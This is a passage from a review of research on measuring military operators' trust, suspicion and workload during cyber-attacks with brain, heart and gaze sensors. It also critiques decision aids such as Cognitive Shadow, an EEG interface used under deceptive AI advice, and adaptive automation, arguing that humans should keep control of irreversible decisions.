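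The predictions were less accurate when the researchers tested the method on people whose data they had left out entirely. Accuracy was also lower for people whose trust changed sharply, with errors ranging from 7% of the scale for one participant to 21% for another. This is a serious weakness because an attack is most likely to matter when trust ought to change sharply.

### The problem of finding true labels

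A program can learn to recognise a mental state only from examples that somebody has labelled. People can label a speech recording by listening to it and agreeing on the words, but nobody can check a recording of brain activity to see whether the person was suspicious.

Asking operators is the most direct way to track their mental state, but *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* points out that a task's outcome can affect the ratings people give afterwards. An operator who learns that the system was under attack may honestly but mistakenly remember having doubted it. A program trained on such ratings would reproduce their biases.

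Another option is to label by behaviour, for example by marking a moment as "trusting" if a manager accepts a recommendation. But *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that people can rely on an aid they don't trust. A program trained on such labels could therefore learn to mistake a busy manager for a trusting one.

Researchers can also label data by what was happening in the experiment, such as "attack" or "no attack". These labels are accurate, but a program trained on them may learn to recognise side effects of the attack. For example, if a false track makes the display brighter, pupils will shrink whether or not anyone has noticed the track. The program would appear to detect awareness in the simulator but fail with a different display.

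Unawareness of an attack is the hardest state to label, because asking operators "Have you noticed an attack?" makes them look for one. Researchers could instead stop the simulation, ask operators to describe the situation in their own words, and check whether they mention the attack. This interrupts or ends the run, so each operator provides only a few examples.

*Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a study of people supervising automation, argues for assessing in real time whether an operator trusts an agent too much or too little, so that the problem can be addressed. Even a perfect measurement of trust would not be enough for this, because the assessment also depends on how reliable the agent is at that moment, which an attacker changes and tries to hide. An operator with high trust in a compromised aid may have the same heart rate, brain activity and gaze as one with high trust in an intact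 aid.

### Brain activity during suspicion

Hirshfield, who helped write the 2014 definition of suspicion, has looked for signs of it in the brain. *Using Noninvasive Brain Measurement to Explore the Psychological Effects of Computer Malfunctions* (Hirshfield, 2014) describes an experiment in which people searched the web while wearing fNIRS and skin conductance sensors. The experimenters introduced two computer malfunctions and surveyed participants after each session. Changes in participants' emotional state and mental effort correlated with the suspicion and trust they reported.

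A malfunction also annoys people and interrupts their work, so the brain response may have come from frustration, which people can feel without suspecting an attack. The experiment links fNIRS signals to a bad experience with a computer that included some suspicion, but a crew would need a more specific measure.

A second study, by Calhoun and colleagues, tried to control suspicion more directly. Ten people watched video messages from a partner while on-screen text instructed them to "Be Suspicious" or "Be Trusting", which gave the researchers a clear label for every message. But looking for deception on instruction may involve different mental processes from slowly realising, unprompted, that something is wrong, which is what operators need to do in an attack.

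In a later experiment that Eloy and colleagues summarise, Hirshfield's team had people make survival decisions using information from a partner who was secretly working with the experimenters. Three areas near the surface of the brain were more active when the situation encouraged suspicion than when the partner seemed trustworthy. A program then identified suspicion with an average accuracy of 76% when tested each time on a person whose data it had not been trained on. Rindfuss and colleagues' method had trouble with this kind of test, and the 76% result is the best evidence that a brain measure of suspicion might work on new people.

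It's still unclear whether the program detected suspicion or hard thinking. Two of the three areas, the frontopolar area and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, were also more active in Eloy and colleagues' own experiment when mental demand increased. Some overlap would be expected if mental effort is part of suspicion. The third area, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, is linked to thinking about other people's intentions, so it could be more informative. To distinguish suspicion from mental effort, researchers would need to compare suspicious people with people doing an equally difficult task that gave them no reason for suspicion. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that the program would classify a manager as suspicious just for being busy with eight contacts.

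Eloy and colleagues studied trust in software by having 19 pairs of students work with an AI agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. Brain activity in the 15 seconds before a decision could help predict whether someone would trust the agent. That would be enough time for a colleague to ask a question. The agent varied in how reliable it was and how openly it gave its reasons, but no one used it to deceive the students, so the result concerns trust under ordinary conditions.

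### What an attack does to pilots and computer users

Sensors can reveal an attack's effect on a person only if the attack has one. *Predicting individual differences to cyber attacks* (Pyke and Rovira, 2021) presented people with scenarios of different kinds of attack. High-risk attacks led to more arousal and more negative emotion than low-risk ones. Phishing, in which an attacker pretends to be someone the victim trusts, produced weaker emotional responses than ransomware, which locks files and demands money.

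Ransomware is obvious to its victims, while phishing works only if it seems normal. An enemy who changes the range of one missile in a database is doing something closer to phishing. Bodily signals are therefore likely to be weakest during the attacks that crews most need help noticing. Pyke and Rovira also found that people who knew more about attacks reacted more strongly to differences in risk and had less trust in the situations described. The same attack could therefore produce a clear signal in an expert but almost none in a novice.

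Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, put airline pilots in a flight simulator and recorded their eye movements. According to the review *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, the simulated cyber-attack led to more wrong decisions, higher workload and weaker trust in the aircraft's systems. It did not slow the pilots' responses to alarms, so a supervisor who watched only reaction times would have thought they were coping. The review also explains that an attacker who knows pilots' standard procedures can use them to steer the pilots' behaviour, so a quick and correct response to a false alarm may be what the attacker wants.

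### Sixty-one seafarers with a false position

The experiment closest to the one the Canadian review described took place on a simulated ship's bridge. *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (Kurt and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 qualified seafarers on a passage through the Istanbul Strait, a narrow and busy waterway. During the passage, the experimenters falsified the ship's satellite positioning. In a real spoofing attack, an enemy transmits false signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position, so the ship can appear to be in the middle of the channel when it is heading for the shore.

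Both groups faced the attack. Beforehand, the control group received a routine briefing, while the test group's briefing covered cyber threats and how to stay aware of them. Kurt and colleagues collected EEG, eye-tracking and other physiological data, gathered participants' own reports, and measured how well they navigated.

| Measure | Test group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Vigilance, estimated from EEG | Higher (p = 0.027) |
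| Stress and workload | Lower |
| Reported awareness of anomalies, and suspicion | Higher |
| Gaze | More checks against independent sources, less reliance on the main electronic display |
| Overall performance index | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Safe passages | A larger proportion |

A p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is, but the size can be estimated roughly by assuming that the groups were about equal in size and that the researchers compared their averages with a standard test. The difference in vigilance would then be just under 0.6 of a standard deviation. If one seafarer were picked at random from each group, the one who had the cyber briefing would have the higher vigilance about 66% of the time. A guess at a seafarer's group from the EEG measure alone would be right about 61% of the time.

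On the same assumptions, the difference in performance was at least 0.9 of a standard deviation, so a test-group member would outperform a control-group member at least 73% of the time. The result of the passage therefore separated the groups more clearly than their brain activity did. An instructor who only wanted to know whether the briefing worked would not have needed the EEG. The sensors are more useful for explaining why it worked. The gaze data may be the most valuable for this, because they suggest that the briefing changed what people checked, which an instructor can teach.

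According to suspicion theory, suspicion adds mental effort, so the combination of more suspicion and less workload is surprising. Perhaps the briefing told people what to do when something looked wrong, so they didn't have to work it out in the strait. The control group may have spent more effort making sense of a display that contradicted the view from the bridge. If so, the effort comes from being suspicious without a plan, and crews need a procedure for checking as well as a warning.

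The result also makes it harder to recognise an attack from operators' stress. The better-prepared seafarers were less stressed and performed better, so a supervisor looking for worried people would have found more of them in the group that understood less. Low stress could mean that an operator has the attack under control or hasn't noticed it. The supervisor would need to know what the operator was checking to tell which.

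Seafarers who received the cyber briefing may have been more alert from the first minute because they expected trouble, so the difference in vigilance does not show that EEG detected a reaction to the false position. Researchers could settle this by comparing each person's signals just before and just after the spoofing began. The reports of suspicion have a similar weakness, since people who have just heard about cyber threats may think "suspicious" is the right answer. Gaze and performance are harder to influence in this way.

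Since both groups faced an attack, the comparison also doesn't measure how much of a burden the extra checking would be on an ordinary voyage. The test group's lower workload is encouraging, but two more groups, one given each briefing and neither facing an attack, would provide better evidence.

The seafarers were professionals doing realistic work, so they are better stand-ins for air battle managers than students are. But they could check the ship's position by radar or by looking out of the window, whereas an air battle manager may have no such check on a distant contact. The seafarers were also using a navigation display, and no software was advising them what to do next.

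### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that 2% of the time, an attack is under way and the operator hasn't noticed it. A program called a classifier uses the operator's bodily signals to detect these moments and raise an alarm. It raises the alarm in 80% of them (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 80% of all other moments (its specificity).

Out of 1,000 moments, the operator is unaware of an attack in 20, and the classifier raises an alarm for 16 of these. It also raises an alarm for 196 of the remaining 980. Only 16 of its 212 alarms, about 7.5%, are correct. As with alerts from attack-detection software, the share of correct alarms depends heavily on how often the problem being detected occurs.

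| Share of time that the operator is unaware of an attack | Alarms in 1,000 moments | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 212 | 16 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 80% |

If the classifier ran every 45 seconds, it would run 320 times in a four-hour shift and raise about 68 alarms, of which five would be correct. The operator would face a false alarm about every four minutes. Most people would stop responding to the alarms well before the end of the shift.

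At the 2% rate, a classifier that catches 80% of the important moments would have to raise no alarm in 98.4% of the others for half its alarms to be right. Waiting for two alarms in a row would also help, and about 25% of these double alarms would be right if the classifier's errors were independent. But a tired or unusually tense operator would probably trigger one false alarm after another, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second alarm would also take another 45 seconds, in which a contact at 900 kilometres an hour flies 11 kilometres.

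The assumed 80% is generous, since the signals of a person who hasn't noticed an attack should look much like those of a person who isn't under attack. However, people might register that something is wrong without being conscious of it, so Calhoun and colleagues describe planned experiments on whether brain activity differs during phishing attacks. If it does, a sensor could provide information that the operator doesn't have, which would be the strongest argument for wearing one.

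Combining the classifier with a technical warning system would solve the base-rate problem but make the sensor less useful. If the software detects an attack and the operator remains calm, they are probably unaware of it, and the obvious response is to tell them. Bodily signals might then show whether an overloaded operator had taken in the warning. Asking the operator to repeat it would also show this, and radio operators already repeat messages routinely.

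### Training, review and live command

These difficulties matter least in training because the instructor controls the attack. If the instructor puts an attack into half the runs, a much larger share of the alarms will be correct. The instructor also knows when each attack started, and the analysis can wait until the exercise is over.

| | Training | Review after an operation | Live command |
|---|---|---|---|
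| Does anyone know when the attack began? | Yes | Perhaps, after an investigation | Often not |
| Time available for analysis | Hours | Days or weeks | Seconds |
| Likely cost of a false alarm | An unnecessary question | A misleading explanation | A distracted crew, or work taken from someone who was coping |

Suppose an instructor inserts a false track 12 minutes into an exercise and the manager challenges it at minute 19. The computer's log would show only a seven-minute delay. Eye-tracking might show that the manager looked at the track and then at a second source in minute 13. The manager noticed the problem quickly but hesitated to act, so more practice at spotting false tracks would be the wrong remedy. Another manager with the same delay might not have looked at the track until minute 18.

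Training can also use measures that are too weak to judge an individual. A guess about one seafarer from the EEG measure would be wrong about 39% of the time, but the averages for groups of about 30 people still showed a difference. An air force could use group averages to compare two kinds of briefing without giving any manager a personal score.

Recordings could help investigators after an operation. The inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown couldn't establish whether an operator had discounted the airliner's altitude, misread it or called up the wrong track. A gaze recording might have shown whether he looked at the number and for how long, though not what he thought it meant. Investigators would have to interpret stress signals carefully, because almost everyone on that ship would have had a high heart rate whether or not they were reading the display correctly.

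Live use is the most promising but has the weakest evidence. A commander who could see that one weapons director was overloaded might reassign two fighters to someone else before mistakes happened. Rindfuss and colleagues needed two trained people to fit their sensors, and they accept that wearing all six kinds at work is unrealistic. They hope one or two will eventually be enough, but have not yet tested how well their method works with fewer. They also computed all their estimates after the sessions.

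A live monitoring system would have to do better than the people already in the room. A senior director can ask "What do you make of that track?" and learn in a few seconds whether the operator has noticed a problem and what they think is causing it. The question interrupts the operator, and the director may be too busy to ask it, so an automatic measure could be of some use. But an alarm that is wrong 12 times out of 13 would interrupt people more often and give the director less information. Current evidence reasonably supports air forces using eye-tracking in training, but it offers very little support for live alarms about operators' awareness.

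### Privacy, consent and attacks on the sensors

Recordings made to measure workload also contain other personal information. Heart signals can reveal an irregular rhythm, and data from many shifts may show poor sleep, heavy drinking or personal trouble. Officers whose careers depend on medical fitness have good reason to worry about who will see these data. Rindfuss and colleagues note that operators must accept the sensors if they are to wear them consistently. An air battle manager who suspects that a bad reading could end a flying career may fasten the sensor strap loosely.

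Consent is also less free in a military unit than in a university laboratory. A junior officer who refuses a sensor may look uncooperative to the person who writes their annual report, whereas a student who leaves an experiment loses only a small payment. Air forces could reduce the pressure by keeping training data out of personnel and medical files, deleting raw signals after the debriefing and letting each operator see their own results first. These measures would weaken the baselines, because the best ones come from long records of the same person. They might also mean that nobody acts on a real sign of heart disease, so operators should decide in advance whether they want to be told of one.

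Even if including race in the formula improved its predictions for 12 volunteers, race has no proper place in a judgement about an officer. A live system that used age or race to estimate trust would give two people of different ages or races different scores, even if their signals and behaviour were the same. Individual baselines are a fairer way to handle differences between people.

Consent becomes harder still when operators don't have to wear a sensor. Calhoun and colleagues describe a prototype that uses a camera to measure blood oxygenation at a distance from the head. Its developers tested it on small groups who held their breath or did a demanding task, and compared it with a conventional device in the first tests. A camera would be more comfortable than a cap during a long shift, but it would remove the operator's simplest way of refusing, which is to take the sensor off.

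An enemy would also value data on operators' mental state. AFOSR, the US Air Force's office for basic research, describes how understanding trust and suspicion could help cyber operations target particular people and moments. It adds that a successful attack affects people's later trust in their systems, which could guide the timing of the next attack. A file showing that a certain crew becomes drowsy after three hours and rarely questions its aid on night shifts would help an enemy choose whom to attack and when. Even data from training would reveal who is slow to become suspicious.

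An attacker might also tamper with the mental-state readings, which doesn't require access to the radar or the decision aid. Making an alert operator appear exhausted could persuade a commander to replace the one person who had noticed the attack. The attacker could also hide the attack's effect from everyone else by making an overwhelmed operator appear calm.

Changing the baseline would be harder to notice than changing the live signal. Suppose a manager's normal heart rate is 65 beats per minute and the system reports stress at 15 beats above normal. If an attacker changes the stored baseline to 78, a heart rate of 80 no longer triggers a report, although the heart rate on the screen is correct. Shifting one sensor's clock by two minutes would make the manager's reaction to a false track appear beside whatever happened two minutes later.

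Ordinary faults, such as the wireless interference in the F-16 simulator, can also spoil readings. Keeping a separate copy of the baselines and checking heart rate with two independent devices would make tampering harder. If the readings disagree or disappear, the display should show the operator's state as unknown, because a commander could easily mistake a missing warning for a sign that the operator is coping.

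## Decision aids that monitor the operator

Measuring an operator's mental state is useful only if it leads to some action. Cognitive Shadow, a program from the defence company Thales, learns how an expert makes decisions and warns when a new decision doesn't fit the pattern. Researchers in Britain have tried using brain signals to overrule people whom an AI has misled. STAR-SKY is a flight simulator for studying when a machine should take over part of a pilot's work. No published study of these systems reports testing air battle managers.

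### How Cognitive Shadow learns

Canada's defence research agency is considering Cognitive Shadow, according to Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026). The program collects a person's decisions on many cases and looks for a rule that would have produced them, a method called policy capturing. Salvan (2022) lists seven learning methods that the program trains on these decisions, including neural networks and decision trees, which ask a series of simple questions about each case.

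*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple classification rule that also works as an example for aircraft. Each track has seven features, such as whether it is transmitting its identity. The rule classifies a track as friendly if up to two features are suspicious, uncertain if three or four are, and suspect if five or more are.

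| Suspicious features | Correct label | Manager A's labels | Manager B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Friendly | 40 friendly | 40 friendly |
| 3–4 | Uncertain | 27 uncertain, 3 friendly | 27 uncertain, 3 friendly |
| 5 | Suspect | 8 suspect, 2 uncertain | 2 suspect, 8 uncertain |
| 6–7 | Suspect | 20 suspect | 20 suspect |

The program uses the manager's past labels and isn't given the rule. In the simplest version, it predicts the label the manager has used most often for tracks with the same number of suspicious features. For manager A, this reproduces the correct rule, so if A makes the same five errors on another 100 tracks, the program will warn about all of them.

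The program learns from manager B that five suspicious features mean "uncertain". It will warn B about the three tracks wrongly labelled friendly but not about the eight suspect tracks labelled uncertain. It will also warn B twice for correctly labelling a track as suspect. A model of one person can therefore catch that person's lapses but also copies their mistaken beliefs.

The real problem is harder because the program has to learn that only the number of suspicious features matters. Seven yes-or-no features can occur in 128 combinations, and many of them will not have appeared in the first 100 tracks.

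### Warning afterwards or advising beforehand

Cognitive Shadow can recommend a decision in advance, or wait for the operator's decision and give a warning only if its own recommendation differs. *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (Lafond, Labonté and colleagues, 2020) tested both modes in a simulation where people judged the threat posed by aircraft. Recommendations in advance gave no advantage over working without the program. Warnings afterwards made both the people and the program's model of them more accurate, and the benefit lasted when the researchers unexpectedly removed the tool. Neither mode changed workload. People trusted the warnings less at first, but this soon passed.

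One likely reason is that people who get only warnings have to form their own judgement first. Their decisions also give the program cleaner examples, because it has not already influenced those decisions. The lasting benefit suggests that people did not become dependent on the tool, at least over one experiment.

*Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 university students and staff chose how an aircraft should avoid bad weather. For half of them, a program learned from 130 of each person's ordinary decisions and then tried to predict 20 more. It correctly predicted 72% of their first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Participants could change their minds when the program disagreed, and they switched to its choice in about half of these cases, which raised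 agreement to 86%.

That could mean the program caught participants' lapses, or that they gave in to it. The task had no correct answer to settle this, because participants could weigh fuel against distance from the storm as they liked.

The researchers also tested a new way to teach the program. In 20 other cases, participants changed one feature until their second choice became the better one, much as an instructor might ask a manager how little fuel would have made them send the other fighters. The program learned from these altered cases only for the other half of the participants, and it predicted their choices less accurately, at 59%. When the researchers trained both kinds of model for every participant, the gap shrank to three percentage points (67% against 64%) and was not statistically significant. The new method worked better for people who made small changes, which show more precisely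 where a preference switches.

There is little evidence from experts. *Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions* (2022) describes a feasibility study with four experienced pilots in a simulated unstable landing approach. Heather Neyedli, who leads the research at Dalhousie, says her team almost never works directly with military experts and instead recreates their tasks for other people.

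Schulze and colleagues have so far tested 35 people, mostly students, without the program. Participants classified 30 vessels in each 12-minute scenario, about 81% of them correctly. In the three main scenarios, they missed 25% to 40% of the suspect vessels, usually labeling them uncertain. A program trained on such decisions could learn to underrate threats, as one did from manager B. In the next phase, the program will recommend a label as soon as a participant selects a vessel. This resembles the mode that had no advantage in 2020, so warnings would be worth testing too.

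### Reading a judgement from brain signals

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), a preprint funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a brain-computer interface that goes further and replaces the operator's decision with its own. Seventeen people wearing virtual reality headsets and EEG caps watched the ground from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. An AI framed objects it classed as targets in red and the others in blue, and participants knew it could be wrong. Half of the trials were in dim light to make the task harder. The published accuracies imply that about 17% of the frames in dim light were the wrong colour.

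For each participant, the researchers took the EEG from 0.2 seconds before the frame appeared to 0.8 seconds after. They reduced it to measures such as the average voltage at each electrode, then trained a classifier to predict whether the participant's decision would be correct. The classifier also gave a confidence score, which determined how much its prediction counted in a team vote. Participants worked alone, and a computer combined their recorded responses into every possible team of two, four, six or eight.

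Baker and colleagues don't explain how a prediction of "correct" or "incorrect" becomes a vote for "target" or "not a target". If the program reversed answers it expected to be wrong, its votes depended on people's button presses as well as their brain signals, although the researchers say the method relies on brain signals alone.

| How a team of eight decided, in dim light | Accuracy on all trials | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
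|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Interface alone | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Interface and stated confidence | 93.3% | 63.2% |
| Best individual member | 91.0% | 82.6% |

When the AI was wrong, the average person was right only 43.5% of the time, so the interface was a considerable improvement. The best member of each team did even better, but a team might not know who that was.

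However, the figures imply that the interface was right about 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 99% for a majority vote. It therefore beats the majority only if more than about 10% of the AI's advice is wrong. Combining the interface with people's stated confidence is better still, until about 40% of the advice is wrong. A crew that doesn't know whether it is under attack should prefer the combination.

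### Does the visual brain keep the truth?

Baker and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the brain's visual areas register the object correctly even when the person then follows the AI's wrong advice. Their main evidence is that the average EEG differed between targets and other objects even on trials where participants accepted the wrong advice.

The EEG difference could also be a response to the colour of the frames, because whenever the AI was wrong, targets had blue frames and other objects had red ones. In that case, it would not show whether the brain had recognised the object. The researchers could check by looking at trials where the AI was right, when the colours were the other way round. The difference would reverse direction in those trials if it followed the colour, but not if it followed the object.

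The preprint also contradicts itself about which signals mattered in dim light. In one passage, they are activity over frontal and motor areas, which reflects effort and uncertainty. In another, they are mostly visual signals about 0.27 seconds after the frame appeared, which is what the explanation requires.

The 11.7 million simulated team decisions all come from 17 people, and two randomly chosen teams of eight share nearly four members on average, so the effective sample is much smaller. Participants made only about 400 individual decisions under wrong advice in dim light. The researchers also appear to have applied each final classifier to all of a participant's trials, including those used to train it, which would overstate its accuracy on new trials.

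Baker and colleagues suggest using the interface to prompt a second look when a team confidently agrees with an AI but the brain signals conflict with that answer. However, the interface was most accurate, at about 68%, when people had very little confidence, so it did best where they already had doubts rather than where they were confidently mistaken. People were right on only 31% of those low-confidence trials, so reversing their answers would have scored 69% without any EEG, although nobody could have done this without knowing that the AI was wrong.

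Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to air battle management. Participants could see the object itself, but an air battle manager usually sees a computer-drawn symbol. If an attacker has falsified the track, the manager's visual system has no true image to register. The method would suit a drone operator watching video much better.

### Moving work between person and machine

Adaptive allocation means shifting tasks between a person and a machine as conditions change. The idea is well established in military research. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski) examined what should trigger such a shift on a warship. STAR-SKY is a testbed for the same question in combat aircraft. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Thales and a French air force research centre, want to use it to study how workload,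 fatigue, trust and other factors should affect the division of tasks (*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, 2026).

Participants fly a simulated Rafale fighter, attack ground targets, refuel in flight and avoid missiles. They wear a smartwatch, a chest strap and an fNIRS sensor on the forehead, while a radar tracks their breathing and heartbeat without contact. The pilot study compared flying without help, with an autopilot that participants could switch on, and with an AI that offered to take over altitude and heading.

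| Average result | No help | Autopilot | AI offers to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. The averages would fit four people flying each version twice, with three targets per flight. In that case, participants would have missed eight of 24 targets with no help, three with the autopilot and two with the AI, a difference of only one target between the autopilot and the AI. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Participants flew with no help, then with the autopilot, then with the AI, and repeated that order, so the AI flights came two places later on average than the unassisted ones.

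The pilot results also include no sensor data, so they don't show that software can use workload, fatigue or trust to choose the right moment for a handover. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) consider it not yet technically feasible to base such decisions on noisy bodily signals. In their experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, they instead calculated workload from the combination of tasks on the screen. Their software could also predict workload five seconds ahead because it had the script for the session, but an air battle has no such script.

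In a study by Vogl and colleagues, 24 Army aviators did four jobs at once while software either suggested automating one of them or took it over. Aviators who could decide whether to hand over a job understood the situation better after a handover and spent less time watching the automated jobs, but their workload was not significantly lower. Displays that explained what the automation was doing increased workload. The researchers therefore recommend making handovers voluntary and showing explanations only when they are needed.

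They interpret less monitoring by operators as a sign of better trust. Monitoring the automation less saves effort while it works, but also makes a failure easier to miss. Explanations on request have a similar weakness during an attack, because an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to ask for one.

### Displays that respond to attention and trust

A display can also adapt without taking over any of the operator's work. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* reports an experiment in which pilots did other combat tasks while a simulated autopilot appeared to fly. With an attention calibration system running, the pilots performed better, trusted the autopilot more and reported less workload. The added trust is a benefit only if the autopilot is reliable enough to justify it.

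Scielzo and Lin see adaptive displays as a main way to support human-machine teams, and a live rating of the operator's trust could help to control such a display. It is hard to decide what the display should do when trust falls. Reassuring messages may lead a manager to drop a justified suspicion. Showing readings from an independent sensor would be safer, because they could either support or contradict the aid.

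| System | What it watches | What it does | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Shadow | The operator's decisions | Recommends a decision or warns of a departure from the pattern | The operator |
| Brain-computer interface | EEG around the moment the AI's advice appears | Substitutes a judgement or adds it to the team's votes | The program that combines the votes |
| STAR-SKY | Bodily signals and performance | Offers to take over part of the flying | The pilot, except possibly in emergencies |
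| The Army's allocation software | Workload calculated from the tasks | Suggests automating a job or takes it over | The aviator or the software, depending on the setting |

A substitution needs much stronger evidence than a warning, because a mistaken substitution can change the decision itself. Rejecting a mistaken warning takes the operator a few seconds.

### When an unusual decision is the right one

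Cognitive Shadow treats a decision that departs from the manager's habits as a possible error, but during an attack the unusual decision may be correct. Suppose an attacker gives an airliner's track six suspicious features. A manager who has always labelled such tracks suspect hears from a fighter pilot that the aircraft is an airliner, and labels it friendly. The program, which doesn't have the pilot's report, warns the manager. A second manager who believes the false features and labels the track suspect gets no warning.

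The program is therefore better suited to catching operators' lapses than to detecting tampering. Daniel Lafond of Thales calls it a "security net" for situations of ambiguity, overload and fatigue. But operators could still come to assume that no warning means nothing is wrong, as some officers seem to have done when a warning program missed a cyber-attack on their ground vehicle.

Thales addresses over-reliance by having the program monitor itself. A second model, or meta-model, learns when the first tends to be wrong, so that the program can warn the operator. Schulze and colleagues plan to test this by showing a confidence value beside each recommendation.

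This could work well for errors that somebody has already identified. With the correct labels for manager B's tracks, a meta-model could learn that the program is unreliable when there are five suspicious features. With only B's own labels, it would learn where the program failed to imitate B, but it would miss the error they share. It would also have little data on a new attack to learn from. Operators can trust the confidence value too much, as they can any other advice, so researchers should check whether people reject more bad recommendations when it is low.

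### Handing over work during an attack

Automation that takes work from an overloaded operator may remove a human check just when an error would be most serious. Asking the operator for consent is only a partial safeguard. In a study by Ranes and colleagues, aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to automate when their workload was high.

An attacker could also overload the manager on purpose, for example by filling the screen with false tracks, so that the manager hands identification to an aid the attacker controls. Suppose the manager becomes overloaded on 20% of shifts without an attack and 80% of shifts with one. If 5% of all shifts have an attack, overload raises the probability of an attack from 5% to 17%. If 20% of shifts have an attack, overload raises it from 20% to 50%.

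Handing over to a riskier aid may still be the better choice, because overload also worsens the manager's own judgement. Refusing all help could do more damage than the attack. The exception is when the attacker wants one particular airliner shot down, because a single error by the aid could then be enough.

Paul and colleagues respond to the loss of human control by giving the machine fast physical actions and standard procedures, and leaving people to interpret the situation, set goals and weigh risks against each other. But they also say their system may let the AI bypass the human when time is too short. Vogl and colleagues would likewise keep forced takeovers for emergencies, citing the argument that these can be a vital safety net if an operator is incapacitated or responds too late.

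That argument is strongest for a pilot who has lost consciousness, because an aircraft that nobody is flying will crash. An air battle manager who stops responding usually has colleagues who can take over, and some decisions can wait. Software could take over fuel calculations or routine radio settings with little risk, since the crew can check and correct them later. Because a missile launch is irreversible, overload is a reason to pass that decision to another officer rather than to the software.
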